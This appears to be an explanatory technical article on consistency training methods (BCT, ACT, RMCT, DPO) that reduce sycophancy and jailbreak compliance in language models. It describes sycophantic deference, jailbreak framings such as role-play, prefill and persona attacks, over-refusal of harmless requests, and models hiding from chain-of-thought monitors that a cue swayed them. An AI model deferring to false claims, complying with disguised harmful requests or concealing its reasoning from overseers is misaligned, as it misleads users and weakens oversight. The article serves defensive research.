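# Activation-level and output-level consistency training against sycophancy

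## Sycophantic cues, paired prompts and the inside of a transformer

Consistency training fine-tunes a language model to answer a prompt the same way whether or not the prompt contains irrelevant text, such as the user's opinion about the answer. Researchers have used it mainly to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to change an answer to suit the user, and compliance with jailbreaks, which are texts written to make a model fulfil requests it would normally refuse.

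The method has two main versions. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the words the model produces. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the numbers the model computes internally while it reads the prompt. Both use the model's own behaviour on the plain prompt as the target, so nobody has to write correct answers.

### Sycophancy, cues and the paired prompt

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used "sycophancy" to mean a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. They tested five AI assistants and found that accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even if the user added "but I'm really not sure". Training is probably part of the cause. Developers tune assistants on human judgements of which response is better, and in the data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, matching the user's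 views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, give a newer definition of factual sycophancy that leaves out approval. They define it as movement towards a user's unsupported mistaken claim, relative to the answer the model would otherwise give. They left out the motive because the four frontier models they tested also followed false claims that the prompt attributed to somebody else, and followed the user's claim about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the answer. Deference to users is still common. In one of their tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time. Half of those suggestions were correct, so the figures measure deference rather than error.

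The comparative definition suits consistency training because it needs only two answers to the same question. The cue is the text that makes those answers differ. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) defines a cue as text that points to one answer option without giving valid evidence for it. A user's hint and an earlier answer planted in the conversation are both cues. Text that happens to point to the right option is still a cue if it gives no valid evidence for that option at the time.

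Take a question in two forms:

> **Clean prompt:** Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere? (A) Oxygen (B) Nitrogen (C) Argon (D) Carbon dioxide
>
> **Wrapped prompt:** I think the answer is (A), but I'd like your view. Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere? (A) Oxygen (B) Nitrogen (C) Argon (D) Carbon dioxide

A model that answers (B) to the clean prompt and (A) to the wrapped one is sycophantic, because the added sentence contains no information about air. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses training pairs that follow this pattern, with the user stating a preference for a wrong option. The text after the opinion is identical in both prompts, and ACT depends on that.

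### Jailbreaks and the assumption of good clean behaviour

A jailbreak fits the same description. Irpan and colleagues describe a model that ignores a direct request for help building a bomb but complies when someone asks for realistic fiction about building bombs. The clean prompt is the bare harmful request, and the wrapped prompt is the same request inside a role-play, a story or a long list of innocent tasks. On this view, sycophancy and jailbreaks are both failures of robustness to added text, and one training method might address both.

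Jailbreaks differ from sycophantic cues in two ways, though. The user's opinion about the atmosphere contains no instructions, whereas a jailbreak usually does (stay in character, never decline), and a model has to disregard those instructions while still obeying ordinary ones. The position of jailbreak text also varies more, and some jailbreaks add it after the request.

Either way, the training can only pass on behaviour that the model already has. If the model fulfils a harmful request when asked plainly, consistency training will teach it to fulfil that request reliably. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only those jailbreak examples where the model refused the clean prompt and complied with the wrapped one. Training against sycophancy depends less on the model handling the clean prompt well. Suppose a model wrongly answers (A) to the clean question about the atmosphere. Training then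 pushes it towards (A) on the wrapped prompt too, so the mistake remains, but the user's opinion no longer determines the answer. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), who introduced BCT in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, count it as an advantage that the method works without correct labels.

Consistency training requires that the model's answer to the clean prompt be free of sycophancy. Africa and Mani (2026) warn in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that "consistency is not the same as correctness". They deliberately made models sycophantic and then applied consistency training, which more often than not made the sycophancy worse.

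### Earlier consistency methods

Machine-learning researchers used consistency training well before anyone applied it to sycophancy, usually because labelled data were scarce. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) paraphrased unlabelled texts by translating them into another language and back. They then trained the model to bring its prediction for each paraphrase closer to its prediction for the original, which was computed with a fixed copy of the model's current weights. With only 20 labelled film reviews and many unlabelled ones, their classifier reached an error rate of 4.20% and beat the best previous model, which had trained on 25,000 labelled reviews.

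The method is safe only if the alteration preserves the correct label. A paraphrase that turned a bad review into a good one would teach the model something false. The same condition applies to cues. If the added text contains real evidence, training the model to ignore it teaches the model to disregard evidence.

That work concerned consistent outputs, whereas Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, worked on internal representations. They altered one image in two random ways, passed both versions through the same network and trained it to make the resulting vectors similar. A network can do this trivially by producing the same vector for every image, so they used a stop-gradient, which treats one of the two vectors as a constant so that training adjusts the network only through the other. Without it, accuracy on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark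 fell from 67.7% to 0.1%, the level of guessing. ACT also uses a stop-gradient, treating the activations from the clean prompt as the constant. Irpan and colleagues name both papers as precursors to their work.

### What a transformer computes

Current language models are transformers, and they produce text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. This account draws on *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). The model first replaces each token of the prompt with a vector, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96).

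A layer computes something from a vector and adds the result back to it, without ever overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, but that does no processing itself. Each token position has one such vector, which holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one.

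Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and at a given position each head assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one. The weights sum to one. The head then transforms the vectors at those positions, adds them together in proportion to the weights and writes the total into the stream at the current position. No head can read from a later position. The second block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It responds to patterns in the vector it finds there and adds further vectors according to which patterns are present. For position *i* in layer *l*, with *x* standing for the residual stream:

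> *m* = *x*(*i*, *l*−1) + Attention(*x*(1, *l*−1), …, *x*(*i*, *l*−1))
>
> *x*(*i*, *l*) = *m* + MLP(*m*)

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

In the wrapped version of the atmosphere question, the opinion comes first. The tokens from "Which gas" onwards start with the same looked-up vectors as in the clean prompt, and the MLPs cannot move information between positions. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. So the user's "(A)" can affect the answer only if some attention head copies information about it to a later position.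 This may take several steps, with one head copying the information to a token in the question and another copying it from there to the position where the answer begins. The opinion's positions contain no information about the question, because the question comes after them.

### Training the output and training the activations

A model's weights are the numbers in its attention and MLP matrices, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular prompt, including the residual-stream vectors. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights on new examples after the model's main training. The trainer defines a loss, a number that is high when the model does the wrong thing, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower it. "Training the activations" is therefore shorthand, since BCT and ACT both change the weights. They differ in where the trainer measures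 the loss.

Africa and Mani write the general aim of consistency training as making this average small:

> E[ *d*( *f*(*x*, τ₁), *f*(*x*, τ₂) ) ]

Here *x* is the underlying question, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it (such as clean and wrapped), *f* is what the trainer measures from the model in each case, and *d* is how far apart the two measurements are. For BCT, *f* is the model's output, and the target is the model's own answer to the clean prompt. For ACT, *f* is the residual stream at the prompt tokens that the two versions share. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, add two more options for *f*, the attention weights (AttCT) and the hidden states inside the MLP blocks (MLPCT).

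The choice of *f* matters because each loss constrains only part of what the model does. BCT's loss allows any internal change that makes the model answer "(B)". ACT's loss doesn't include the answer, so the method assumes the model will answer correctly once it processes the question as it would in the clean prompt.

Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* measures 4,096 by 4,096, it has almost 17 million entries, while *B* and *A* together have about 65,000 at rank 8. *B* starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins, and removing *BA* restores the original model.

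Gautam and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention matrices. Irpan and colleagues also trained only the attention blocks, to save memory. The MLP weights therefore stayed fixed in both studies, and training could change only how the attention heads select and move information. Training all the weights might give different results.

### How researchers measure the effects

The simplest measure of sycophancy is the share of answers that resist the cue. Irpan and colleagues insert a wrong suggestion into questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and count how often the model avoids the suggested option. This measure is easy to interpret but slightly unfair, since a model that would have chosen the same option without the suggestion still counts as having given in.

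Chua and colleagues correct for that with the biased reasoning rate (BRR):

> BRR = P(suggested wrong answer | wrapped prompt) − P(suggested wrong answer | clean prompt)

Suppose a model picks the suggested wrong option on 10 of 100 questions without the cue and on 33 with it. It resists the cue 67% of the time, and its BRR is 23 percentage points. A BRR of zero means the cue has no net effect, and a negative BRR means the model avoids the option the user favours. Papers often report the BRR ratio, which is the BRR after training divided by the BRR before. BRR does not measure accuracy. A model that answered (C) to every question would have a BRR of zero, so researchers also report accuracy on the clean questions.

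Since the BRR evaluations use only wrong suggestions, Gupta and colleagues measure two further rates. Harmful-cue following is how often a wrong cue makes the model choose the cued option, among questions it answers correctly without a cue. Helpful-cue following is how often a correct cue leads the model to the right answer, among questions it gets wrong without a cue.

For jailbreaks, the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests, presented with jailbreak text, that the model fulfils. A model can reach an ASR of zero by refusing everything, so researchers also need to measure over-refusal. A model over-refuses when it rejects a harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, because it resembles a harmful one. Irpan and colleagues report the share of these harmless requests that the model answers, and they use another language model as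 the judge for both measures. Their over-refusal test is small, with 86 prompts from one collection and 105 from another, all chosen because they look dangerous. The judge also records only whether the model refused, so a useless answer counts the same as a good one.

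## Training the output: how bias-augmented consistency training works

BCT is supervised fine-tuning, which makes a chosen response to a prompt more likely. For each question, the trainer first gives the model the clean prompt and records its answer, which is (B) in the atmosphere example. The trainer then fine-tunes the model to give that same answer to the wrapped prompt, where the user suggests (A). In a blog post on the method, Irpan, Turner and colleagues describe this as teaching the model what to say.

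The model generates the answers with its initial weights before training starts, and they stay fixed during training. (On-policy consistency training, a later variant, trains on text that the model generates during training.) Answers from an older model would be easier to reuse, but they could pass on that model's weaknesses and outdated rules, so Irpan and colleagues count the method as consistency training only if the model being trained generates the answers.

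### The loss

The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target. Write *w* for the wrapped prompt, *y* for the answer to the clean prompt and π for the model's probabilities:

> *L* = −log π(*y* | *w*) = −Σ log π(*y*(*t*) | *w*, *y*(1), …, *y*(*t*−1))

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer, and the model predicts each one from the wrapped prompt and the answer tokens before it. Suppose the answer is a single letter, (B), and the user's opinion has lowered the probability of (B) to 0.30. The loss is −ln 0.30, or 1.20. If training raises the probability to 0.90, the loss falls to 0.11.

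The correction also shrinks as the model's probability for (B) rises. The derivative of the loss with respect to the model's score for (B), before softmax, is that probability minus one, so training pushes the score up with a strength of 0.70 at the start and 0.10 at the end. For the same reason, wrapped prompts that never swayed the model contribute little to training.

Chua and colleagues sampled each clean answer according to the model's own probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. If a model answers the clean question with (B) 80% of the time and (A) 20% of the time, about one target in five will be (A). The average loss is lowest when the model also gives (B) with probability 0.80 on the wrapped prompt, and that minimum is 0.50, not zero. BCT therefore trains the model to reproduce the whole spread of its clean answers, including the wrong ones, which can be common.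 When Gupta and colleagues trained two small open models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, only 45% and 53% of the targets were correct.

### The original experiment

Chua and colleagues designed BCT to address misleading chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. A model swayed by a user's hint often argues for the hinted option without mentioning the hint. They worked with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and built 10,000 training pairs from three sets of science and reasoning questions. Half of the pairs asked for written reasoning and half for a direct answer.

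In every pair, the user suggested a randomly chosen answer, so the suggestion was sometimes right. Chua and colleagues wanted the model's reasoning to be unrelated to the cue, whereas a model that saw only wrong suggestions might learn to avoid whatever the user favours. They used 64 paraphrases of the cue, added a negated version ("I don't think the answer is …") and varied where the cue appeared in the prompt. To preserve the model's ability to follow instructions, they mixed in 10,000 general requests, again with GPT-3.5's own responses.

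Training a model further on its own answers might change its behaviour even if the prompts contain no cues. Chua and colleagues therefore trained a control model on clean prompts paired with clean answers, with the same instruction data. They tested all the models on questions from other datasets, using the trained cue and eight kinds of bias not included in training. The table gives the BRR in percentage points, except for "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, where it gives how often the model changed its answer.

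| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Earlier example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained biases | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT cut the effect of the trained cue by 86% and the average effect of the untrained biases by 37%. The control accounts for about a third of each reduction. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the control, it achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction for the trained cue on Gemma, but it made Llama follow cues more.

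The transfer to other biases was uneven. Chua and colleagues suspect that arguments for a wrong option kept most of their influence because the model copies flawed steps from them, whereas most of the other cues just draw it towards an option. The order of the options adds no text that a model could learn to ignore. Varying the wording of the training cues helped considerably. The BRR ratio on the untrained biases was 0.63 with the paraphrases, compared with 0.80 with a single wording. BCT did not make the model more consistent in general. After training, its answers to ten rewordings of the same question varied slightly more than before, and as much as the control's.

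### Differences between recipes

Later papers use the name BCT for procedures that differ in ways that can affect the results, such as which tokens count towards the loss. Chua and colleagues could not exclude the prompt when using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so their model also learned to predict the text of the questions and cues. Irpan and colleagues define the loss over the response only. The choice may matter little when responses contain long written reasoning, but a multiple-choice prompt can be a hundred tokens long and its answer only one. Gupta and colleagues included the prompt and asked for direct letter answers. Most of their loss tokens, they note, came from question text, so most of the training signal was unrelated to consistency.

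They also trained a response-only version on Gemma, which resisted untrained cues better than any other method they tried on that model. That version also left out the instruction data and used a learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) ten times larger, so we can't tell from the comparison which change helped.

The instruction data is meant to keep the model from learning to ignore what users ask for. Chua and colleagues' model scored 8.35 on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions, before training, 8.41 after training with this data, and 8.25 after training without it. The consistency pairs can be a small share of the mix. With 2,000 pairs among 100,000 examples, the BRR ratio on untrained biases was still 0.66. Chua and colleagues kept the whole procedure self-supervised by using GPT-3.5's own responses to the general requests. The instruction responses in Gupta and colleagues'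 mix came from other models, so their BCT models also learned some of those models' style.

The number of epochs, or passes through the training data, also varies. Irpan and colleagues used one, as did Gupta and colleagues. Gautam and colleagues used three when they trained against persona attacks, in which a list of biographical facts leads the model to speak as a figure such as Hitler. They had only 200 consistency pairs and 200 instruction examples, and repeating so few fixed answers makes a model more likely to memorise their wording.

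Gautam and colleagues changed the loss for prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply ("Yes, absolutely"). They replaced the sampled answer with a new training target, the original model's full set of probabilities for the first token of its reply to the plain request. Training reduced the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between this target and the model's predictions at each position in the attacker's text. They also added a few ordinary refusals to the training data so that the model could not make the two distributions agree by complying with every request.

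Gupta and colleagues put every cue before the question so that ACT and BCT could use the same training prompts. Chua and colleagues varied the cue's position, so their BCT models were trained on some positions that Gupta and colleagues' models were not.

### What the loss leaves free

Internal changes that lead to the same output have the same BCT loss. For example, an attention head might stop copying the user's "(A)" to later positions, or it might keep copying the "(A)" while a later layer cancels the effect on the answer. Gautam and colleagues therefore describe the internal representations as free to drift during BCT.

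BCT needs no access to activations, so it works on a model that a company offers only through a fine-tuning service. The clean and wrapped prompts also don't need to share a particular sequence of tokens, because only the response has to match. The loss covers every token of the response, so training can shape behaviour that develops over a long reply.

When the target includes written reasoning, the model must reproduce an entire argument and not just a letter. Chua and colleagues found that this helped somewhat. On untrained biases, with the model reasoning before it answered, the BRR ratio was 0.62 after training that included reasoning and 0.70 after training almost entirely on direct answers. They also read 971 chains of thought, looking for persuasive, coherent arguments for the wrong option in the cue. BCT reduced the share of these arguments from 27.2% to 15.1%. Such arguments are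 hard to catch by checking individual steps, but BCT doesn't require anyone to judge whether the steps are true.

### Cues that the model stops mentioning

Full reasoning targets have the drawback that they never mention a user's opinion, because the model writes them in response to the clean prompt, which contains none. Suppose that the model would have answered the wrapped prompt with "You suggested oxygen, and that seems right, so (A)". BCT makes both the mention of the suggestion and the choice of (A) less likely. A model that stops mentioning the suggestion but still picks (A) has therefore moved partway towards the target, but people reading its reasoning can no longer see that the user swayed it.

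Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call this obfuscation in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. They worry about it because developers monitor models by reading their chains of thought. The original BCT experiment could hardly have detected the problem, because GPT-3.5 rarely mentioned the user's suggestion even before BCT. Chua and colleagues found a mention in only 4% of the 84 swayed responses they checked from GPT-3.5, and in none of the 42 from the BCT model.

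Imran and colleagues propose rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), which drops the target text altogether. For each question the model writes many responses to the wrapped prompt and many to the clean one. A program records whether each response gives the cued answer (*T* = 1) or not (*T* = 0) and computes the rate for each prompt, *p*(wrapped) and *p*(clean). Each response to the wrapped prompt then earns a reward:

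> *r* = −(*p*(wrapped) − *p*(clean)) × (*T* − *p*(wrapped))

Suppose the model answers (A) 40% of the time when the user suggests it and 5% of the time without the suggestion. A response that gives (A) earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other response earns −0.35 × −0.40 = +0.14. A reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring responses more likely, while a penalty discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. Once the two rates are equal, every reward is zero. If the model starts avoiding (A) because the user favours it, the signs reverse and training makes (A) more likely again.

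The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a response may mention the suggestion or leave it out. The method also doesn't strictly need a clean prompt. A trainer can instead move the rates for several versions of a question towards their average, which suits biases such as the order of the options, where no neutral version exists.

Imran and colleagues compared RMCT with BCT on Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 20B. They trained the models on one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong option, and tested them on six kinds, using questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. They counted how often adding the cue switched the model to the cued answer, and how often the response mentioned the cue when that happened.

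BCT reduced switching more than RMCT did on the trained cue. Across the five untrained cues, the two methods did equally well on Llama, but only RMCT clearly reduced switching on GPT OSS, mainly because BCT made that model more likely to defend a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation. The methods differed more in how often the models mentioned the cue. BCT made these mentions much rarer on both models, for the trained cue and on average for the untrained ones. In a control trained on clean prompts and clean answers, mentions stayed near the original level, which suggests that the consistency targets caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself. RMCT did not significantly reduce mentions of any untrained cue, though it did reduce mentions of the trained cue on GPT OSS.

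This is fair evidence that BCT hides cues, with some complications. Both models answered fewer than one in five of the clean questions correctly, and Imran and colleagues sampled one response per prompt, so some of the switches must be due to chance. Each training method also changes which questions remain in the count, so BCT might have fixed the cases where the model openly deferred to the cue and left those where it deferred without mentioning it. The Llama results count against that explanation, because both methods reduced switching on untrained cues by the same amount but only BCT made mentions rarer. The definition of a mention is broad, though, and includes indirect references that a monitor might miss without knowing the cue in advance.

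RMCT takes more computation than BCT. Imran and colleagues used only 64 questions, but they sampled 128 responses to both versions of each question, for a total of 16,384 responses that could each run to thousands of tokens. Their BCT runs used 2,048 consistency pairs, and in their tuning experiments BCT needed at least 2,000 to have a significant effect. RMCT therefore suits cases with few questions and ample computing power.

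The reward has another weakness, which appeared when Gupta and colleagues ran RMCT on models that answered with a single letter. Like the BRR, the reward ignores accuracy, so it does not penalise a model that gives the same letter every time. At some learning rates Gemma nearly collapsed into doing this, and the version they kept still answered (D) to 54% of clean questions. BCT would penalise such a model, because most BCT targets contain other letters. Imran and colleagues had described an optional extra reward that holds the clean rate near its starting value, but judged it unnecessary for their experiments, where accuracy on clean questions barely changed. The models in those experiments also reasoned before answering, and Gupta and colleagues caution that their own RMCT runs did not reproduce that set-up.

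### Preference training on the same pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps BCT's target text and adds a response to avoid. It trains a model on a prompt with two responses, one preferred and one not. Irpan and colleagues used the wrapped prompt, with the model's clean answer *y* as the preferred response and its answer to the wrapped prompt, *y′*, as the other. They regard the result as a variant of BCT that also pushes the model away from its current bad response. With π₀ for the original model's probabilities, the standard DPO loss is:

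> *L* = −log σ( β [ log( π(*y* | *w*) / π₀(*y* | *w*) ) − log( π(*y′* | *w*) / π₀(*y′* | *w*) ) ] )

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model. At the start π equals π₀, so the loss is 0.69 for every pair. It falls as the clean answer gains probability relative to the cued one, so it can fall even while the clean answer becomes less likely, if the cued answer loses probability faster. BCT's loss falls only when the clean answer becomes more likely. When the two responses are identical, the model learns nothing from the pair under DPO, but BCT still reinforces the answer.

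DPO's results varied by model. On Gemma 2 2B, it raised the share of answers that avoided the user's wrong suggestion from 48.9% to 72.0%, compared with 61.7% for BCT. On the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash, DPO lowered that share from 86.0% to 73.0%, while BCT raised it to 89.2%. This may be because Gemini already resisted most suggestions. Many of its paired responses may have differed only in wording, in which case DPO would have trained the model away from good answers. Against jailbreaks, DPO on Gemini was about as effective as BCT, but on one test the model then answered only 63.8% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 73.1% after BCT and 98.1% before training.

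## Training the activations: how activation consistency training works

ACT relies on the assumption that a model which processes the wrapped prompt like the clean one will also answer it the same way. Irpan and colleagues checked this assumption before training.

### The patching test

Activation patching runs a model on one prompt while overwriting some of its activations with ones recorded from another prompt. If the answer changes, the overwritten activations must have influenced it. Irpan and colleagues recorded the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B on an MMLU question alone (the clean prompt). They then ran the model on the same question with a suggested wrong answer (the wrapped prompt) and swapped in the recorded vectors. The clean prompt is shorter, so they added filler tokens at its start to align the ends of the two prompts. They stopped patching when the response began.

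| Layers patched | Answers that avoid the suggested option |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Layer 20 only | 65% |
| All layers | 86% |

The result for patching all layers is about as high as it could be. Gemma 2 2B answers 61% of these questions correctly without a cue. If its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, it will pick any particular one about 13% of the time and avoid it 87% of the time. Full patching therefore seems to remove nearly all of the cue's effect. Irpan and colleagues attribute the remaining 14% either to ordinary factual errors or to the model attending to the cue once the response had begun. This estimate makes factual errors the more likely explanation.

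Patching simulates a model with zero ACT loss, so it gives an idea of what perfect training could achieve. Actual training took the same model from 49% to 64%.

According to the paper's main text, patching overwrites every prompt position, but according to a figure caption, it overwrites only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. The caption fits the layer-20 result better. If every position had clean vectors at layer 20, later layers would work only from those vectors, and the first token of the response would be exactly the one the clean prompt produces. If only the shared ending had clean vectors, attention heads in later layers could copy the suggestion again from the cue's positions. Patching every layer prevents this because it overwrites whatever the heads have just copied. Irpan and colleagues concluded that training should cover all layers.

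### The loss

ACT trains the model to reach the patched state by itself. Write *w* for the wrapped prompt, *c* for the clean one, θ for the weights during training and θ₀ for the weights before it:

> *L* = average over *l* and *t* of ‖ *h*(*l*, *t*; *w*, θ) − sg[ *h*(*l*, *t*; *c*, θ₀) ] ‖²

Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the residual-stream vector after layer *l* at token *t*. The double bars and the exponent stand for the squared distance between the two vectors, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The average runs over all layers and over the shared tokens at the end of the two prompts.

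Real vectors have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Take a single layer and two shared tokens:

| Token | Clean vector | Wrapped vector | Difference | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.0, 1.0) | (2.6, 1.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 |
| 2 | (0.5, −1.0) | (0.9, −1.0) | (0.4, 0.0) | 0.16 |

The loss is the mean of 1.00 and 0.16, which is 0.58. In this case, its derivative with respect to each wrapped vector is the difference in the fourth column, so training pulls token 1 towards its clean value two and a half times as hard as token 2. Training can change the vectors only by adjusting the weights so that the next run produces vectors closer to the clean ones, for instance by making an attention head copy less from the user's opinion.

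The symbol sg is the stop-gradient, which makes the clean vectors constants. Without it, training could also reduce the loss by changing how the model processes the clean prompt. A model that came to favour (A) on both prompts could then have a loss of zero. Using the original weights for the clean run also keeps the target from drifting over thousands of training steps, as it could if it were computed with the current weights.

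Gautam and colleagues get the clean vectors by running the clean prompt with the LoRA matrices switched off, so they need only one copy of the weights. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compute the clean vectors once and store them, so each training step runs only the wrapped prompt.

Irpan and colleagues multiply the loss by 0.0001, so the 0.58 in the example becomes 0.000058. They give BCT's loss a weight of 1. They found that the small factor worked well across model sizes and that even small gradients from activations could greatly change a model's behaviour. Africa and Mani use the same factor to prevent numerical overflow, since activations can reach magnitudes of 100 to 300 or more and the loss squares their differences.

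The factors match, but the losses are on different scales, so a loss weight from one paper does not carry over to another. Irpan and colleagues add up the squared differences across the entries of each vector, while Africa and Mani average them, which makes the loss 4,000 times smaller for a vector with 4,000 entries. Shah and colleagues add up the distances over layers and tokens, so their loss grows with the length of the shared text.

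Raw distances also give long vectors more influence. A difference of 1% in a vector of length 300 adds 9 to the sum of squared distances, while the same relative difference in a vector of length 10 adds only 0.01. Layers with large activations can therefore dominate the training.

### Why the loss covers only the shared suffix

In early experiments, Irpan and colleagues matched the activations at every position, and the model's behaviour diverged. Training became more stable when they restricted the loss to the shared suffix, the longest run of identical tokens at the end of the two prompts. A program can find it by comparing the prompts backwards from the last token until they differ. In the atmosphere example, the suffix starts around "Which gas" and includes the question, the options and the tokens that the chat format adds to close the user's turn and open the model's. Every prompt ends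 with the same special token, so the suffix is never empty.

The reason for the restriction is easier to see with the cue in the middle:

> Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere? I think the answer is (A). (A) Oxygen (B) Nitrogen (C) Argon (D) Carbon dioxide

Causal masking prevents attention heads from reading later positions. Because the question comes before the opinion, the question's tokens have the same vectors as in the clean prompt. Their loss starts at zero, and they provide no information about the cue. Including them would only keep the model close to its original processing as the weights changed.

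The tokens of the opinion have no counterparts in the clean prompt. If training paired each one with the clean-prompt token at the same distance from the end, the model would learn to represent "I think the answer is" with the vectors for other words. That may be why matching every position failed, though Irpan and colleagues do not give a reason.

This leaves the options and the closing tokens. The opinion can affect them because they come after it, and they have a proper target because they also appear in the clean prompt.

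The position of the opinion therefore determines how much of the prompt ACT can train on. If the opinion comes first, the loss covers the whole question. If it comes in the middle, the loss covers the options and what follows. If it comes last, the loss covers only the closing tokens of the chat format. In that case, the opinion doesn't affect the activations at the question and options, so it can influence the answer only through those last few positions or later ones.

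This is why Gupta and colleagues put every training cue at the front. But when cues came at the end, ACT reduced how often the models followed harmful ones by less than a tenth.

### When the prompts share only the chat format

Many jailbreaks rewrite the request completely. In an example from Shah and colleagues, the clean prompt asks how to make explosives. The wrapped prompt asks, on behalf of a chemistry professor who teaches lab safety, about the reactive compounds and processes involved. The two requests have no ending in common, so the shared suffix is only the six or so tokens that mark the end of the user's message, the start of the model's turn and, in models that reason before answering, the start of the reasoning.

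Six tokens can still provide a useful target. When the original model starts its turn after reading the bare request, its vectors already reflect what the user asked for and largely determine whether the response opens with a refusal. Training moves the vectors for the disguised request to match them. Shah and colleagues describe the disguised text as collapsing onto the model's existing representation of the harm, and in their tests matching the vectors was enough for a strong defence against jailbreaks.

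The short suffix also makes the method easier to apply. The chat format adds the same tokens to every prompt, so the trainer doesn't need to know where the jailbreak text sits in the message. But the loss leaves out every token of the user's message, so information about the disguise can remain there, and the model can still attend to it while writing its response.

ACT provides no training signal when the added text comes after the prompt, as in a prefill attack. In a blog post, Gautam, Shah and colleagues explain that the prompt tokens have identical activations with and without the attack because they come before it. The loss on those tokens therefore starts at zero.

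### What a loss of zero would guarantee

If training reduced the loss on a wrapped prompt to exactly zero, the last layer's vector at the last prompt token would equal the original model's vector on the clean prompt. The model computes its scores for the next token from that vector. As long as training left the final conversion into scores unchanged, the first token of the response would have the same probabilities as in the original model on the clean prompt. The cue would then have no effect on an answer that consists of a single letter.

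Later tokens have no such guarantee. Suppose the response starts with "The answer is". The word "The" has its clean probability, but when the model predicts the token after "is", its attention heads can read from every earlier position, including those of the user's opinion. ACT never trained the vectors at those positions, and it applies no loss to response tokens. A head could therefore still copy the "(A)" at this point, and a longer response has more positions where this can happen. Training may have changed the heads in ways that also reduce this copying, but the loss can reach zero without that change.

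A loss of zero also doesn't guarantee that the trained model still processes clean prompts as it used to. The loss compares the trained model on the wrapped prompt with the original model on the clean prompt, and the trained model never runs on the clean prompt at all. Shah and colleagues deal with this by adding harmless prompts paired with themselves:

> *L*(total) = *L*(wrapped pairs) + λ × *L*(harmless prompts)

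For these extra pairs, the original and the trained model process the same text, so the second term is zero before training and rises if the model's processing of ordinary requests changes. They set λ to 1 in most runs. They report that the added term recovers lost performance on harmless inputs, especially for BCT, to which they added a corresponding term.

In practice the loss does not reach zero, and a small loss can still leave a large effect on the answer. ACT's loss weights all directions of difference equally, but the answer depends more on some directions than on others. In the two-entry example, token 1 differs from its clean vector by (0.6, 0.8). Suppose only the second entry makes the model favour (A). Training could remove the difference in the first entry, lowering the squared distance from 1.00 to 0.64, without changing the answer. BCT's loss would not fall, because it depends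 on the answer's probability.

### Matching MLP states or attention patterns

Gautam and colleagues kept the paired runs but measured the difference between them elsewhere in the transformer. As in ACT, the clean run uses the original weights, and the loss averages over all layers and shared tokens.

MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares numbers inside the MLP blocks. An MLP first expands the vector it receives into a much longer list of numbers, each of which responds to some pattern, and then converts this list into the vector that it adds to the residual stream. MLPCT takes the long list, *u*, from each run and measures the angle between the two:

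> *L*(MLPCT) = 1 − average over *l* and *t* of cos( *u*(wrapped), *u*(clean) )

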